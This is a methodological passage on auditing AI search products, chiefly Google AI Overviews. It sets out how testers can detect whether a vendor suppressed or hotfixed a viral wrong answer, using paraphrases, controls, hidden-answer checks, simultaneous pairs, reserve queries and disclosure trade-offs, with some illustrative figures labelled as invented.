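Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changed individual facts in a model's weights, for example to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They built a dataset called CounterFact, with 21,919 false facts to insert, and scored each edit in three ways:

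- Efficacy: whether the model prefers the new fact when the prompt is the one used for the edit.
- Generalisation: whether it also prefers the new fact when the prompt is a paraphrase.
- Specificity: whether it keeps the old, correct facts about similar subjects. After the Eiffel Tower edit, it should still place the Louvre in Paris.

An edit can do well on the first measure and badly on either of the others. On GPT-2 XL, ordinary fine-tuning scored 100% for efficacy and 88% for generalisation but only 40% for specificity, because it also changed the answers about similar subjects. A more restricted form of fine-tuning scored 99% for efficacy and 70% for specificity but 49% for generalisation, so the model still favoured the old fact on about half the paraphrases. The researchers' own method, ROME, scored 100% for efficacy, 96% for generalisation and 75% for specificity. The unedited model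 scored only 78% for specificity, so ROME had little effect on the answers about similar subjects.

CounterFact calls the prompts for the third measure "neighbourhood prompts", which are easy to confuse with neighbouring prompts. The answers to neighbourhood prompts should stay the same after an edit, so these prompts correspond to harmless controls. A neighbouring prompt for an AI search product gets a wrong answer because of the fault, and a general repair should change that answer.

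In the "disregard" case, suppose that searching for the word produces a chatbot reply in 90% of runs before Google changes anything. Paraphrases such as "meaning of disregard" and neighbouring prompts such as "skip" produce one in 80%. The harmless controls, ordinary words such as "umbrella", produce a correct definition in 95%. The table shows how four possible changes would score on the measures. All the figures are invented, and a run with no AI answer counts as free of the error.

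| Change | Original free of the error | Paraphrases free of the error | Controls with their usual answer | Neighbouring prompts free of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 95% | 20% |
| Narrow block on the exact query | 100% | 20% | 95% | 20% |
| Block on any request to define "disregard" | 100% | 100% | 95% | 20% |
| Broad block on all definition searches | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
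| General repair | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

The three CounterFact measures, in the first three columns of figures, are enough to tell the narrow block, the broad block and the general repair apart. The narrow block scores badly on paraphrases and the broad block on controls. Meng and colleagues combine their scores with a harmonic mean, which one very low score pulls down sharply:

*S* = 3 / (1/*E* + 1/*G* + 1/*C*)

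Here *E* is the score for the original query, *G* for paraphrases, and *C* for controls. The narrow block gets 43%, the general repair 98%, and the broad block zero (the limit of the formula as *C* approaches zero). A simple average would give the narrow block 72% and the broad block 67%, making both look reasonably good.

But blocking every request to define "disregard" also gives a combined score of 98%. The block covers the paraphrases and leaves the controls alone, so it matches the general repair on all three measures. Only the neighbouring prompts in the table distinguish the block from the repair. CounterFact has no equivalent of these prompts because each edit is meant to change only one fact.

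Unlike a search tester, Meng and colleagues also knew what they had edited and could test the model before and after the edit. Someone who starts testing after a report has gone viral usually has no earlier figures for the controls. Saved results from before the report would be the best substitute. Without them, a large set of similar queries gives some idea of how often overviews normally appear.

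It helps if each control differs from the original query in a different way. For the liver-test searches of January 2026, one control could share a keyword with the blocked queries ("foods that are good for the liver") and another could share their topic ("normal range for kidney function tests"). If only the first lost its overview, Google's rule probably matches the word "liver". If only the second did, the rule is more likely to cover questions about test results. Both controls would need to have consistently shown overviews beforehand.

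### Matched pairs

A matched pair of queries, identical except for one name or term, is a convenient way to test whether a product treats that name or term differently. ChatGPT's name filter could be tested this way. If a request for a short poem about David Mayer ended in an error message and the same request about David Meyer produced a poem, the spelling of the surname must have made the difference.

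AI search answers vary more than that filter did, so one pair of queries isn't enough. Suppose a tester asks whether Senator A is fit for office and asks the same about Senator B at the same moment, on the same kind of device. The tester repeats this 20 times. In five pairs both queries bring up an AI answer, and in one pair neither does. These six pairs show no difference. In 13 of the other 14, only Senator A's query gets an answer, and in the remaining one, only Senator B's does.

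If the product treated the names alike, each of those 14 pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 1, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 14) / 2<sup>14</sup>

or about 0.2%. Statisticians call this McNemar's test. It assumes that the pairs are independent of one another, which caching could undermine.

So the product treats the two queries differently, but the test doesn't show why. The vendor may have blocked the query about Senator B after a complaint or an embarrassing answer. It may have a general rule about candidates in a current election, and only Senator B is standing. The web may contain less reliable material about Senator B's health, so the system's confidence is too low for it to show an answer. Or Senator B may have been in the news that week, and the product may hold back answers on trending topics. Only the first explanation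 is a hotfix. Political bias by the vendor is also possible, but the pairs are no better evidence for it than for the other causes.

Further pairs can rule some of these out. If Senator B's overviews are also missing for neutral questions, such as where each senator was born, the name itself is probably the trigger, but if they appear, the combination of name and topic matters. The tester can also put 20 more senators' names into the original question. If Senator B is the only one without an AI answer, the rank test described for paraphrases gives a probability of 1/22, or about 5%, that a particular senator would come last by chance. Even then, the cause might be that Senator B was the only one of the 22 in the news.

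### How neighbouring prompts can mislead

A similar query may fail for a reason unrelated to the original fault. Fortune (2024) noted that the glue advice resurfaced through news coverage. The links showed that Google was no longer relying on the Reddit joke, but a tester who saw only the text could have concluded that it was. Before counting a failure as the same fault, the tester should therefore check for signs of the supposed cause, such as the same source or the same style of reply.

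The hypothesis about the fault may also be wrong, in which case normal results from related queries are misleading. Someone who accepted the security explanation for "disregard" might have tested "override" and "bypass", seen normal definitions, and announced that Google had fixed the fault, even though those words might never have triggered it. Testing related queries that failed before the suspected change avoids this problem. Peters's comparison is useful largely because "ignore" and "skip" had both failed earlier the same day.

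Neighbouring queries prove very little if the tester picks them after seeing the results. Suppose the vendor has fully repaired the fault, but 2% of words still bring up an odd, chatty overview for unrelated reasons. A tester who tries 100 words has an 87% chance of finding at least one such word, since 0.98<sup>100</sup> is about 0.13. That word would look like proof that the fault had survived if the tester posted it alone, but not if they reported it as one failure among 100 words chosen in advance.

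The press coverage of 22 May has a milder form of this problem. The outlets named the words that failed, but none of them listed all the words they had tried. Android Authority came closest to giving a denominator when it said that most other words still worked, but it didn't give a number.

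## Other signs that an answer has been suppressed

A query can stop producing a reported error because the AI answer is now right or because no AI answer appears. The tests described so far count both outcomes as free of the error, but the two outcomes suggest different causes. A corrected answer suggests that the vendor restricted the sources, retrained the model or repaired the fault, or that better pages have appeared on the web. A missing answer suggests suppression or a wider cutback in AI answers, and is no reason to think that the model would now answer correctly.

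The error rate combines the two outcomes:

error rate = *t* × *w*

Here *t* is the trigger rate and *w* is the share of displayed answers that contain the error. The invented example below shows three possible results when a tester runs a query 20 times before a viral report and 20 times after it.

| | AI answer shown | Answer wrong | Error rate | Wrong answers among those shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
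| Before the report | 18 of 20 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| After, answer corrected | 18 of 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| After, answer withheld | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0% | Unknown |
| After, answer mostly withheld | 3 of 20 | 2 | 10% | 67% |

In the last row, the error rate has dropped from 60% to 10%, but the displayed answers are as likely to be wrong as before. A tester who records only whether the error appeared can't see this and could mistake the drop for a fairly good repair.

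An AI overview can appear without answering the query. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, reports that an overview can tell the user that the query might be "a typo or random keyboard input". During the "disregard" episode, Shrivastava (2026), in *Google AI Overviews glitch misreads search queries as commands*, described a short reply followed by a large empty space. Software that only checks whether an overview is present would count both as answers. It is safer to give non-answers their own category, and to record whether a page without an overview shows a notice instead.

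### Answers hidden in the page's code

A results page reaches the browser as HTML, the code that specifies its text and layout, which can include text that the browser doesn't display. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* that some of Google's results pages had an AI Overview hidden in their HTML.

The researchers found the hidden answers while studying the quality of health information. They prepared 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care. Of these, 1,037 came from a public collection of real Bing searches, and the other 471 were neutral, positive and negative versions of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is "safe" or "unsafe" for infants to have juice. On 8 and 9 April 2025, they used an automated Chrome browser with a New York address and no Google account to search for each question and save the page's code.

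Their parser, the program that reads the saved code, first looked for an element that identifies an overview and for the container that holds it. If it found both but not the styling and accompanying elements that visible overviews normally have, it classified the overview as hidden. A user who opened such a page saw either a notice that no AI Overview was available or nothing, so a page without a notice may still contain a hidden answer.

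| | Visible overviews | Hidden overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 1,272 | 157 |
| Low relevance to the query | About 1% | 16% |
| Agreed with the featured snippet, where there was one | 67% | 31% |

The hidden overviews were worse on both measures, and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. This fits a system that writes an answer, checks it and then decides whether to display it. Low relevance can't be the only reason for hiding answers, since 84% of the hidden ones addressed at least part of the question. Disagreement with the featured snippet doesn't always mean an answer is bad, because sometimes the snippet is wrong.

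In Hu and colleagues' data, Google hid about 11% of the overviews it generated (157 of 1,429), seemingly in ordinary operation. They call these overviews "suppressed", but here the word means hidden in response to a report, and nothing in their data suggests that anyone had reported these queries. A tester who finds a hidden answer to a viral query therefore can't assume that Google hid it because of the publicity.

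The figures are even less helpful to someone who already knows the overview is missing. Of the 1,508 queries, 236 had no visible overview, and 157 of those, or two-thirds, had a hidden one. Even if a targeted block always left a hidden answer, a hidden answer would be only 1.5 times as likely with a block as without one. The ratio could be higher for other topics. Google shows overviews for most questions about babies, but hidden answers may be much less common for queries that rarely get an overview.

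The content of the hidden text is more informative than its existence. If it still recommends glue, Google has not made a general repair, and the original report was probably genuine unless the system picked up the advice from news coverage. If the hidden text is correct, Google may have repaired the fault without lifting the block, or the model may have got the answer right by chance. If there is no hidden text, a block may have stopped the system before it wrote anything.

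Two saved copies of the page's code would be much better evidence, one from when the error was visible and one from a day after the story spread. If the second copy contained the same error in hidden form, the two would show that the model was still making the mistake and that Google had changed only what it displayed. Copies for several harmless control queries, saved on the same two days, would help show whether Google had begun to hide overviews more widely. Hu and colleagues collected their main data at a single point in time, so their study doesn't show how often a visible overview becomes hidden. Hardly anyone saves a page's code before a query goes viral, but the first person to notice an error could do it in a few seconds.

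The 2025 parser may no longer work. Xu and colleagues, who collected their data in March and April 2026, found that Google periodically changes the names and attributes in the page's code, so they located overviews by the AI Overview icon and its label instead. On the pages for seven queries, the "not available" notice was in the code but hidden from users, so a tester who searches the code for that sentence may count a notice that Google never displayed. The layout changed again in August, when Google began to expand some overviews automatically (Schwartz, 2026, *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries*). No one seems to have published a check of the parser on pages from after that change. Before using it, a tester would need to compare its output with a sample of current pages read by hand.

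### How often answers disappear anyway

Even without saved code, a tester may know that an answer appeared on Monday and was gone on Thursday. The disappearance is stronger evidence of suppression if answers rarely disappear when nobody has complained about them.

Xu and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate. Their crawler made 55,393 searches for trending queries over 40 days. Many queries trended on more than one date, which produced 17,867 pairs of observations of the same query on different dates, with no observation of it on a date in between.

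The 95.92% agreement mentioned earlier leaves 4.08% of pairs in which an overview was present on one date and missing on the other. The paper doesn't count disappearances separately, but if answers appeared about as often as they disappeared, an answer vanished in half of those pairs. Overviews were present in 13.7% of all searches, so

P(gone next time | shown now) ≈ (0.0408 / 2) / 0.137 ≈ 0.15

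On this estimate, about one displayed answer in seven was gone the next time the crawler looked, with no known cause.

The true figure could be higher, because queries with many repeats had overviews less often. When the researchers gave every distinct query equal weight, the trigger rate rose from 13.7% to 16.03%. A rough calculation from those two rates puts the trigger rate for repeated queries at about 10%, which raises the estimate to 20%. The true figure could also be lower. Grossman and colleagues found fewer overviews for queries that had just begun trending, so answers may appear more often than they disappear. If they appeared twice as often, the original estimate would fall to about 10%.

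If 15% of overviews disappear between one check and the next without any hotfix, and a block always removes the answer, then a disappearance is about 6.7 times as likely with a block as without. Someone who thought beforehand that a block was 20% likely should raise that to about 63%, so a disappearance is useful evidence but well short of proof. A journalist who follows 100 viral queries should expect about 15 of them to lose their overviews between checks even without a hotfix, and could easily misreport those as suppressed.

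Continued absence adds less evidence of suppression than the number of days suggests. By the same reasoning, a missing overview was back at the next observation in only about 2.4% of cases. That rate is low partly because many of these queries probably never had an overview, and a query that recently had one may be more likely to regain it. Even so, ten days without an overview are far from ten independent pieces of evidence.

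A long record from before the disappearance helps more. If an overview appeared in 30 consecutive checks, the chance that it vanishes between one check and the next is probably below 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This is why the timing in the liver-test case was persuasive.

All these estimates come from trending queries, for which the news and the available web pages change quickly. The trigger rate also jumped on some days, reaching 32.1% on 2 April, when the Artemis II mission launched. Hu and colleagues cite an archive of Google Trends data in which questions about pregnancy and babies make up only 0.05% of trending episodes. Answers to everyday questions like these may be more stable, which would make a disappearance stronger evidence of suppression, but neither study measured their stability.

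### Comparing products and settings

If an answer is missing in one product, a tester can look for it in another. Reporters did this in the autumn of 2025 with questions about Donald Trump's mental state. The Daily Beast's *Google Accused of Blocking Searches About Trump, 79, and Dementia* cites a report by The Verge that the query "does Trump show signs of dementia" brought up a notice that no AI Overview was available. TechBriefly's *Google AI search blocks Trump dementia query summaries* (2025) reports that AI Mode returned only a list of ten links for the same query and for versions that mentioned Alzheimer's or senility.

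AlterNet's *'Gross signs of dementia'* reports that Newsweek then ran its own comparison. Newsweek got no overview for Trump but got one for Joe Biden, as well as answers about Barack Obama and George W. Bush.

The bare list of links in AI Mode is a clearer departure from normal behaviour than the missing overview, because people open AI Mode to get a written answer. The overview's absence is harder to judge. In Xu and colleagues' data from the following spring, all 12 searches that began with "does" produced an overview, but only 7.5% of searches in the politics category did. The Trump query fits both groups, so an overview would be expected from its wording but unlikely given its topic.

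At least one tester also did not see the contrast between presidents. MobileSyrup's *Google potentially hiding AI Overview searches about Trump's mental state* reports that its writer got no overview for any question about Trump or Biden, but did get one about Justin Trudeau's relationship with Katy Perry. The writer may have been searching from another country, since MobileSyrup is a Canadian site, or may have had a different version of the product.

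Google denied any bias or blocking and said that AI Overviews and AI Mode "won't show a response to every query". *Google appears to be throttling AI searches about Trump's obviously addled mental state* (Kennedy, 2025) quotes at length The Verge's reporter, who thought the company might be worried about accuracy on a sensitive subject or about the president's reaction. Google had agreed that week to pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit brought by Trump. The case did not begin with a viral wrong answer, so if Google was blocking queries about Trump's mental state, it was more likely applying a standing rule about the topic than a hotfix.

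If the overview for a viral query no longer appears but AI Mode still recommends glue, Google has probably withheld the overview without fixing the error. A correct answer in AI Mode is weak evidence of a fix because the two products may use different models and retrieve different pages.

Comparing a website with its programming interface can reveal even more. The names that ChatGPT's filter blocked still worked in the programming interface, so the model itself could write them. AI Overviews have no close equivalent. A developer who calls one of Google's Gemini models directly gets neither the customised version used in Search nor the rules that decide when to show an overview. Xu and colleagues argue that an interface designed for audits would make studies like theirs routine.

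Translating the query can expose a block that depends on English keywords. If the Spanish version still produces the error, a block may be targeting the English wording. The normal difference between languages varies by search engine. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) measured trigger rates for Google and the Chinese search company Baidu.

| | Chinese queries | English queries |
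|---|---|---|
| Google | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| Baidu | 82.0% | 4.0% |

For queries like these, an overview that appears in Chinese but not in English would be unusual on Google but normal on Baidu. The study's rates for Google are about seven times the rate that Xu and colleagues found for trending queries, so a tester needs a baseline from similar queries, not one borrowed from another study. A translated query also leads to different web pages, which may not contain the material that caused the error.

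Location seems to matter little within the United States. In September 2024, Hu and colleagues ran 528 pregnancy and baby-care queries as if from five American cities and found overviews for 90.7% to 92.6% of them, depending on the city. The cities didn't differ significantly in how often overviews appeared or, in a sample of 100 queries, in what they said. An overview that appears in Houston but is repeatedly missing in New York would therefore be unusual. The test didn't cover other countries, where laws and product versions differ. The researchers set each location by giving the browser coordinates, because they had found that VPNs and proxy servers may not give Google the intended location.

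The same answer can look different on different devices. On a computer, an overview shows up to three sources beside the text, while a phone may show none until the user taps "Show more", according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). Someone who compares a phone screenshot with a desktop page could conclude that Google had removed the sources. Shrivastava notes that the blank space under the "disregard" replies was less noticeable on phones.

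### What vendors publish and tell reporters

Vendors sometimes reveal what they changed. The most useful statements are specific, like Google's acknowledgement that it had manually removed an overview about the Air India crash. Google was less specific about "disregard", promising a fix without mentioning that it was withholding the overview for that one word in the meantime. MediaPost's *A Word That 'Broke' Google AI Overviews* (2026) covered Liz Reid's account of the cause on 30 June, long after most people had stopped testing.

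Many statements would be true whether or not Google had blocked an answer. One is that Google's products don't answer every query. Another is the company's comment on the health answers that the Guardian had criticised, which ETV Bharat's *Google Pulls AI Overviews For Some Health Queries After Accuracy Concerns* (2026) prints in full. The outlet's own searches are more informative because they show that Google had not withdrawn overviews from every question about normal ranges. On the morning of publication, it was still showing them for the normal ranges of vitamin B12, blood pressure and cholesterol.

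Published system prompts can be a much more precise sign. For example, xAI's prompt changes named the kind of question that had produced bad answers. But an unchanged prompt doesn't rule out a hotfix, because most of the methods a vendor might use don't change the prompt.

Release notes usually cover new models and features, so a single blocked query is unlikely to appear in them. They are more useful for checking whether a model update removed the error instead. If a vendor replaced its model on the day the error disappeared, answers to unrelated queries should have changed too. But dates can mislead. Shrivastava wrote that the "disregard" fault seemed to have begun after Google brought its Gemini 3.5 Flash model into Search, though Google had denied that its latest upgrades caused it.

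An archived results page could supply the missing "before" copy, but a public web archive is unlikely to have saved the results for an obscure query before it became famous. The copy could also come from research data, since Xu and colleagues have released the data from their study of 32,608 distinct queries, and Hu and colleagues have released theirs. A match with a viral query is unlikely, but it would provide a dated copy made by people with no stake in the dispute. An archived copy without an overview is weaker evidence, because the software that saved the page may have received a different version from the one an ordinary user saw.

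### How strongly each sign points to a targeted change

The ranking below is a judgement, except that the estimates above provide rough figures for a single disappearance and for a hidden answer.

| Sign | Strength | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor confirms that it removed the answer | Very strong | Very little |
| A dated change to a published prompt addresses the reported error | Strong | The vendor was already planning the change |
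| Saved code shows the same error visible before the report and hidden afterwards, while controls stay visible | Strong | An ordinary quality filter caught the answer at that moment |
| A long-standing answer disappears just after the report, while controls keep theirs | Fairly strong | The product holds back answers on topics in the news |
| AI Overviews and AI Mode both withhold an answer but respond to closely matched queries | Moderate | A standing rule covers the topic |
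| An answer disappears, with no long record before it | Modest (about 6.7 to 1) | Ordinary turnover |
| The code of a single page contains a hidden answer | Weak (at most 1.5 to 1 for pregnancy and baby-care questions) | Google routinely hides some answers |
| The answer differs between languages or devices | Weak | The versions use different pages or layouts |
| The vendor makes a general statement about quality | Almost none | The vendor would say the same without a block |

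The third and fourth signs show that a change was selective, but not that a person at the company chose the query. An automatic system that withholds answers when a topic attracts sudden attention could produce both signs if the controls attracted none. The best way to check is to include controls that are also in the news but have not been reported to produce errors.

Several weak signs don't necessarily add up to strong evidence, because they may share a cause. Suppose Google has a permanent rule against generating answers about a president's health. A tester would see a notice in place of the overview, a bare list of links in AI Mode, and the same results for every paraphrase. The rule would have produced all three signs, possibly months before anyone complained, so they wouldn't be separate confirmations of a hotfix.

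## How to design and report a reproduction when a hotfix is possible

Short of an admission by the vendor, the best evidence of a hotfix is a comparison of answers from before and after the vendor had a reason to intervene. Nobody can collect the "before" half later, so the work has to start when someone first sees the error. The tester should take these steps in order:

1. Save the results page and the sources it cites.
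2. Run the original query repeatedly before the story spreads.
3. Write down the fault hypothesis, the paraphrases, the neighbouring prompts and the harmless controls.
4. Run all of these queries in the same period.
5. Repeat them on later days.
6. Run a reserve of queries that nobody has used before.

Someone who starts from a stranger's screenshot has missed the first step and probably the second. They can still ask the poster for a saved page and then carry out the remaining steps.

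### The first hour

Testers should save the page before rerunning the query, because reloading may replace the answer. They should click "Show more", take a screenshot of the whole page and save its HTML, which may contain answers that the browser doesn't display. They should also save a copy of each cited source, since its publisher may edit or delete it. Their notes should give the exact query, time and time zone, place, device and browser, whether they were signed in, and whether the answer came from AI Overviews or AI Mode.

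In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products and consulted 49 experts, including staff at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the access channel (such as a website or app) and the location. Most of the forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. A user of AI Overviews can't see the model version, so the exact time of the search is the best substitute. Recipients also wanted to know whether a flaw was already public, but only two of the 12 forms included that question. For a suspected hotfix, the date the flaw became public also shows when the vendor came under pressure to act.

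A saved page is as easy to fake as a screenshot. The tester can partly address this by posting a hash of the file, a short string computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. A hash posted on Monday proves that the file existed by then, but not that it was genuine. A matching answer from a second person who runs the query straight away is better evidence that it was.

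The tester should then run the original query at least 20 times. For an error rate near 50%, Jack and colleagues estimate a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way after 20 runs and 17 points after 30. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, recommends continuing until the margin is small enough for the decision, rather than using a fixed number of runs.

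A few runs are often enough to detect a large difference. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each for each of two countries, and checked how well smaller samples identified the item that a product most often listed first. Eight runs nearly always identified it when it led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points, but only about half the time when the lead was 10 points or less. A few runs should similarly reveal a drop in the error rate from 60% to zero, but not from 60% to 50%.

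### Writing the plan before testing

The plan lists every query, the number of runs and the rules for scoring, so that the results can't influence any of these choices. The scoring rules should cover awkward results, such as refusals and requests for clarification. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues counted both as outcomes and excluded only the 653 requests that failed for technical reasons. Ideally, the person who scores the answers doesn't know which were collected after the suspected fix.

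Busch-Geertsema and colleagues also warn that a change in one prompt's answers after an intervention can be ordinary variation, so a test needs many prompts, each measured before and after. They found that answers varied less for prompts written by researchers than for prompts from existing collections, many of them from real users. A tester who makes up every query may therefore underestimate normal variation. *Don't Measure Once* took its prompts from Google's "People Also Ask" box, which lists questions related to a search and is also a convenient source of controls.

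### Simultaneous pairs

If an answer changes between Monday and Thursday, the tester needs to compare the change with a rerun baseline, which is the difference between two identical searches run at the same moment. The vendor and web publishers have no time to change anything between those two searches, so any difference must come from noise, such as randomness in the model, data centres with different copies of the search index, or experiments that show users different versions.

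The method comes from research on whether Google tailors its results to each user. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, an extended version of a 2013 conference paper, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) ran the same searches at the same time from several accounts, two of which had identical settings. They used differences between the identical accounts' results to measure noise. They also recruited 200 Google users and, whenever one searched, made the same search from two fresh accounts. The users' results differed from the fresh accounts' results more often than the fresh accounts' results differed from each other. The researchers attributed only this excess, which averaged 11.7% of results, to personalisation.

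Grossman and colleagues applied the same idea to AI Overviews with their simultaneous searches. They also made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as adding a question mark or changing "what is" to "what's", and compared the ranked lists of sources on a scale where 1 means identical. Two runs of an identical query scored 0.69, while the edited and original queries scored 0.49. The edits therefore account for only about 0.20 of the 0.51 difference from a perfect match, and noise for the other 0.31. Pairs from a signed-in browser scored slightly higher, at 0.73, so the baseline should use the same kind of account as the test.

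A similar subtraction works for errors. Say that two runs disagree if only one of them contains the error. If the error rate is *p* and the runs are independent, a simultaneous pair disagrees with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If the rate was *p*<sub>1</sub> before a suspected fix and *p*<sub>2</sub> after it, a run from before and a run from after disagree with probability

*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)

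Subtracting the average disagreement of the simultaneous pairs from the two periods leaves

(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

The excess is zero if nothing has changed, however noisy the product is. If the error rate falls from 60% to zero, the excess is 36%. If it falls from 60% to 50%, the excess is 1%, and the tester would need a great many runs to detect it. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues use a similar subtraction to measure how much more an answer changes when the user switches products than when the user repeats the query.

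Simultaneous pairs are harder to interpret while a vendor releases a fix in stages, because one search may reach the old version and the other the new one. A sudden rise in disagreement within pairs could indicate this.

### One period, then later days

Testers should run the original query and all the others in the same sessions, in random order. If they ran the controls on Tuesday and the original on Thursday, a general cutback in AI answers on Wednesday would look like a block on the original.

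Random order also reduces the influence of one search on the next. In autumn 2012, Hannák and colleagues found that a Google search could affect the results of later searches for about 10 minutes. When they searched from a Boston address for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters, the results included branches in Hawaii. They therefore waited 11 minutes between searches. The effect may not exist in AI Overviews, but a tester who runs 20 paraphrases in quick succession in one browser can't rule it out.

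Repeating the set on later days shows whether a change lasts. In *Don't Measure Once*, the overlap between lists of cited sources averaged 0.32 to 0.43 for runs within 24 hours of each other, depending on the topic, and 0.34 to 0.42 for runs on consecutive days. The extra day added almost no variation for these questions, which were mostly about products and services, so a sharp overnight change would have needed an explanation. Longer gaps add more variation. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, Kirsten and colleagues found that the overlap in cited pages over two months was only 18% for AI Overviews, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. Retests after one day, three days and a week are therefore easier to interpret than a single retest two months later.

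### Keeping some queries in reserve

A vendor can't add a query to a blocklist if it has never seen the wording. Organisations that test AI models keep prompts secret for a similar reason. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, with 24,000 prompts. Half are for practice, and a tenth of those are public. The other half are confidential so that developers can't tune their models to them, and MLCommons has further prompts it can swap in to check for such tuning. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, publish their standards for judging AI answers but not their test prompts. They aim to keep 65% of the prompts the same between rounds to compare results over time.

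The vendor can see unpublished queries once the tester has run them. An engineer who looks up a viral query in the search logs could find dozens of similar ones from the same address and block those too. A query the vendor has never seen can't have a "before" measurement, because taking one would put the query in the logs.

Random assignment helps distinguish a query-specific fix from a wider one. The tester writes twice as many paraphrases and neighbouring prompts as necessary, runs a randomly chosen half, and leaves the rest unused until after the suspected fix. Because the split is random, the first half's early error rate is a fair estimate of what the second half's would have been. If the used queries later stop producing the error but the reserve queries still produce it, the vendor has probably targeted the queries it had seen. If neither half produces the error, the fix is wider,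 and could be either a general repair or a block that matches queries by meaning.

Keeping the reserve list of queries secret makes it harder for readers to check the work, so the tester can post a hash of the list at the start and publish the list at the end. The hashed file should include a line of random characters so that no one can guess the queries and confirm the guess by computing the same hash.

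### When the answer could hurt someone

All of this works best if the vendor doesn't yet know about the error. But if an AI Overview recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine, other people may follow the advice while the tester collects data, and even a crude block on one query would protect some of them.

Safety is another reason to wait. If the vendor blocks one wording before anyone has measured the others, outsiders will find it much harder to show that the fault remains, and people who phrase the question differently will keep getting the wrong dose. The British Liver Trust worried about this with the liver-test searches.

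The case for telling the vendor immediately is stronger when an answer could injure someone, because the danger is immediate and waiting gains only a longer baseline. Saving the page and running the query 20 times takes about an hour at most, and the tester can run the other queries after sending the report. The report should include every query known to fail and the fault hypothesis, which may help engineers more than a list of wordings. Holding back the reserve queries is defensible because nobody has run them, so it conceals no known danger. If any of them later fail, the tester should report those too. If the answer is merely silly, testing for a day or two before reporting does little harm.

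Publishing an error is a separate decision from reporting it to the vendor. Longpre and colleagues say that people post many jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, and that a central store of unfixed flaws could attract attackers. Publishing a wrong dose, by contrast, warns users and gives an attacker little to exploit. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive, so an error reported only in private may leave no public record. But publication also leads to news coverage that can change the answer, and gives the vendor a list of wordings to block.

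### Reading the combined results

In the table below, "errors" means the reported error, or the same kind of error, appears in a substantial share of runs. "Clean" means it is absent from enough runs that chance is unlikely to explain its absence. Controls are "normal" if they return their usual AI answers.

| Original | Paraphrases | Neighbours | Controls | Best-supported explanation | Remaining rivals | Next test |
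|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Errors | Errors | Normal | The fault remains and no fix covers these queries | A fix is still rolling out, or the system is copying news coverage | Check the cited sources and repeat in a few days |
| Errors | Errors | Clean | Normal | The fault is narrower than the hypothesis | The vendor has repaired part of it | Write neighbours for a narrower hypothesis |
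| Errors | Clean | Either | Normal | The error depends on the original wording | The paraphrases are poor, or news pages quote the original | Compare the sources for each wording |
| Clean | Errors | Errors | Normal | A hotfix aimed at the original wording | A web page answers that exact wording | Apply the rank test and check whether the answer is missing or corrected |
| Clean | Errors | Clean | Normal | A hotfix for the original wording and a fault narrower than the hypothesis | A partial repair | Write new neighbours, then proceed as in the row above |
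| Clean | Clean | Errors | Normal | A hotfix that covers the whole request | The neighbours fail for another reason | Compare their sources and style with the original error |
| Clean | Clean | Clean | Normal | None, because a false report and a general repair fit equally well | A wide block, changed web pages, a rare error or a wrong hypothesis | Run the reserve queries and look for evidence from before the publicity |
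| Clean | Clean | Clean | Missing | A broad block or a general cutback in AI answers | A general repair that the block conceals | Test unrelated topics, and retest when the controls return |

If the controls are missing in any other combination, the tester should find out how far the cutback reaches before interpreting the rest.

When everything is clean, a reliable copy of the page from before the publicity can at least rule out a false report.

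### An invented case

Everything in this example is invented. At 9:10 on a Monday, a tester searches for "how often should you water a wifi router", and an AI Overview recommends once a week. The only source for this advice is a gardening magazine's April Fools' article. The tester saves the page and the article, then runs the query in 10 simultaneous pairs. The error appears in 12 of the 20 runs. In four pairs, only one run contains it. Independent runs with a 60% error rate would produce 4.8 such pairs on average, so the tester sees no sign that the product is serving stored copies of one answer.

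Pouring water into electrical equipment is dangerous, so the tester reports the answer to the vendor at 10:30. In the report, the tester hypothesises that the system treats April Fools' articles as fact when no serious page answers a question. The tester then writes 40 paraphrases, 20 neighbouring prompts based on other April Fools' articles, and 10 controls, such as "how often should you restart a wifi router". The tester randomly selects half of the paraphrases and half of the neighbouring prompts to hold in reserve, then posts a hash of the plan. By the evening, the tester has run the original query and the 40 remaining prompts 10 times each.

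A screenshot of the answer goes viral on Tuesday. The tester repeats the 41 queries on Thursday and publishes them in an article on Friday. A week later, the tester runs all the queries, including those held in reserve.

| | Monday | Thursday | Friday of the next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, errors | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 20 published paraphrases, errors | 90 of 200 | 86 of 200 | 3 of 200 |
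| 10 published neighbours, errors | 31 of 100 | 29 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| 20 reserve paraphrases, errors | Not run | Not run | 82 of 200 |
| 10 reserve neighbours, errors | Not run | Not run | 30 of 100 |
| 10 controls, usual answer | 96 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 94 of 100 |

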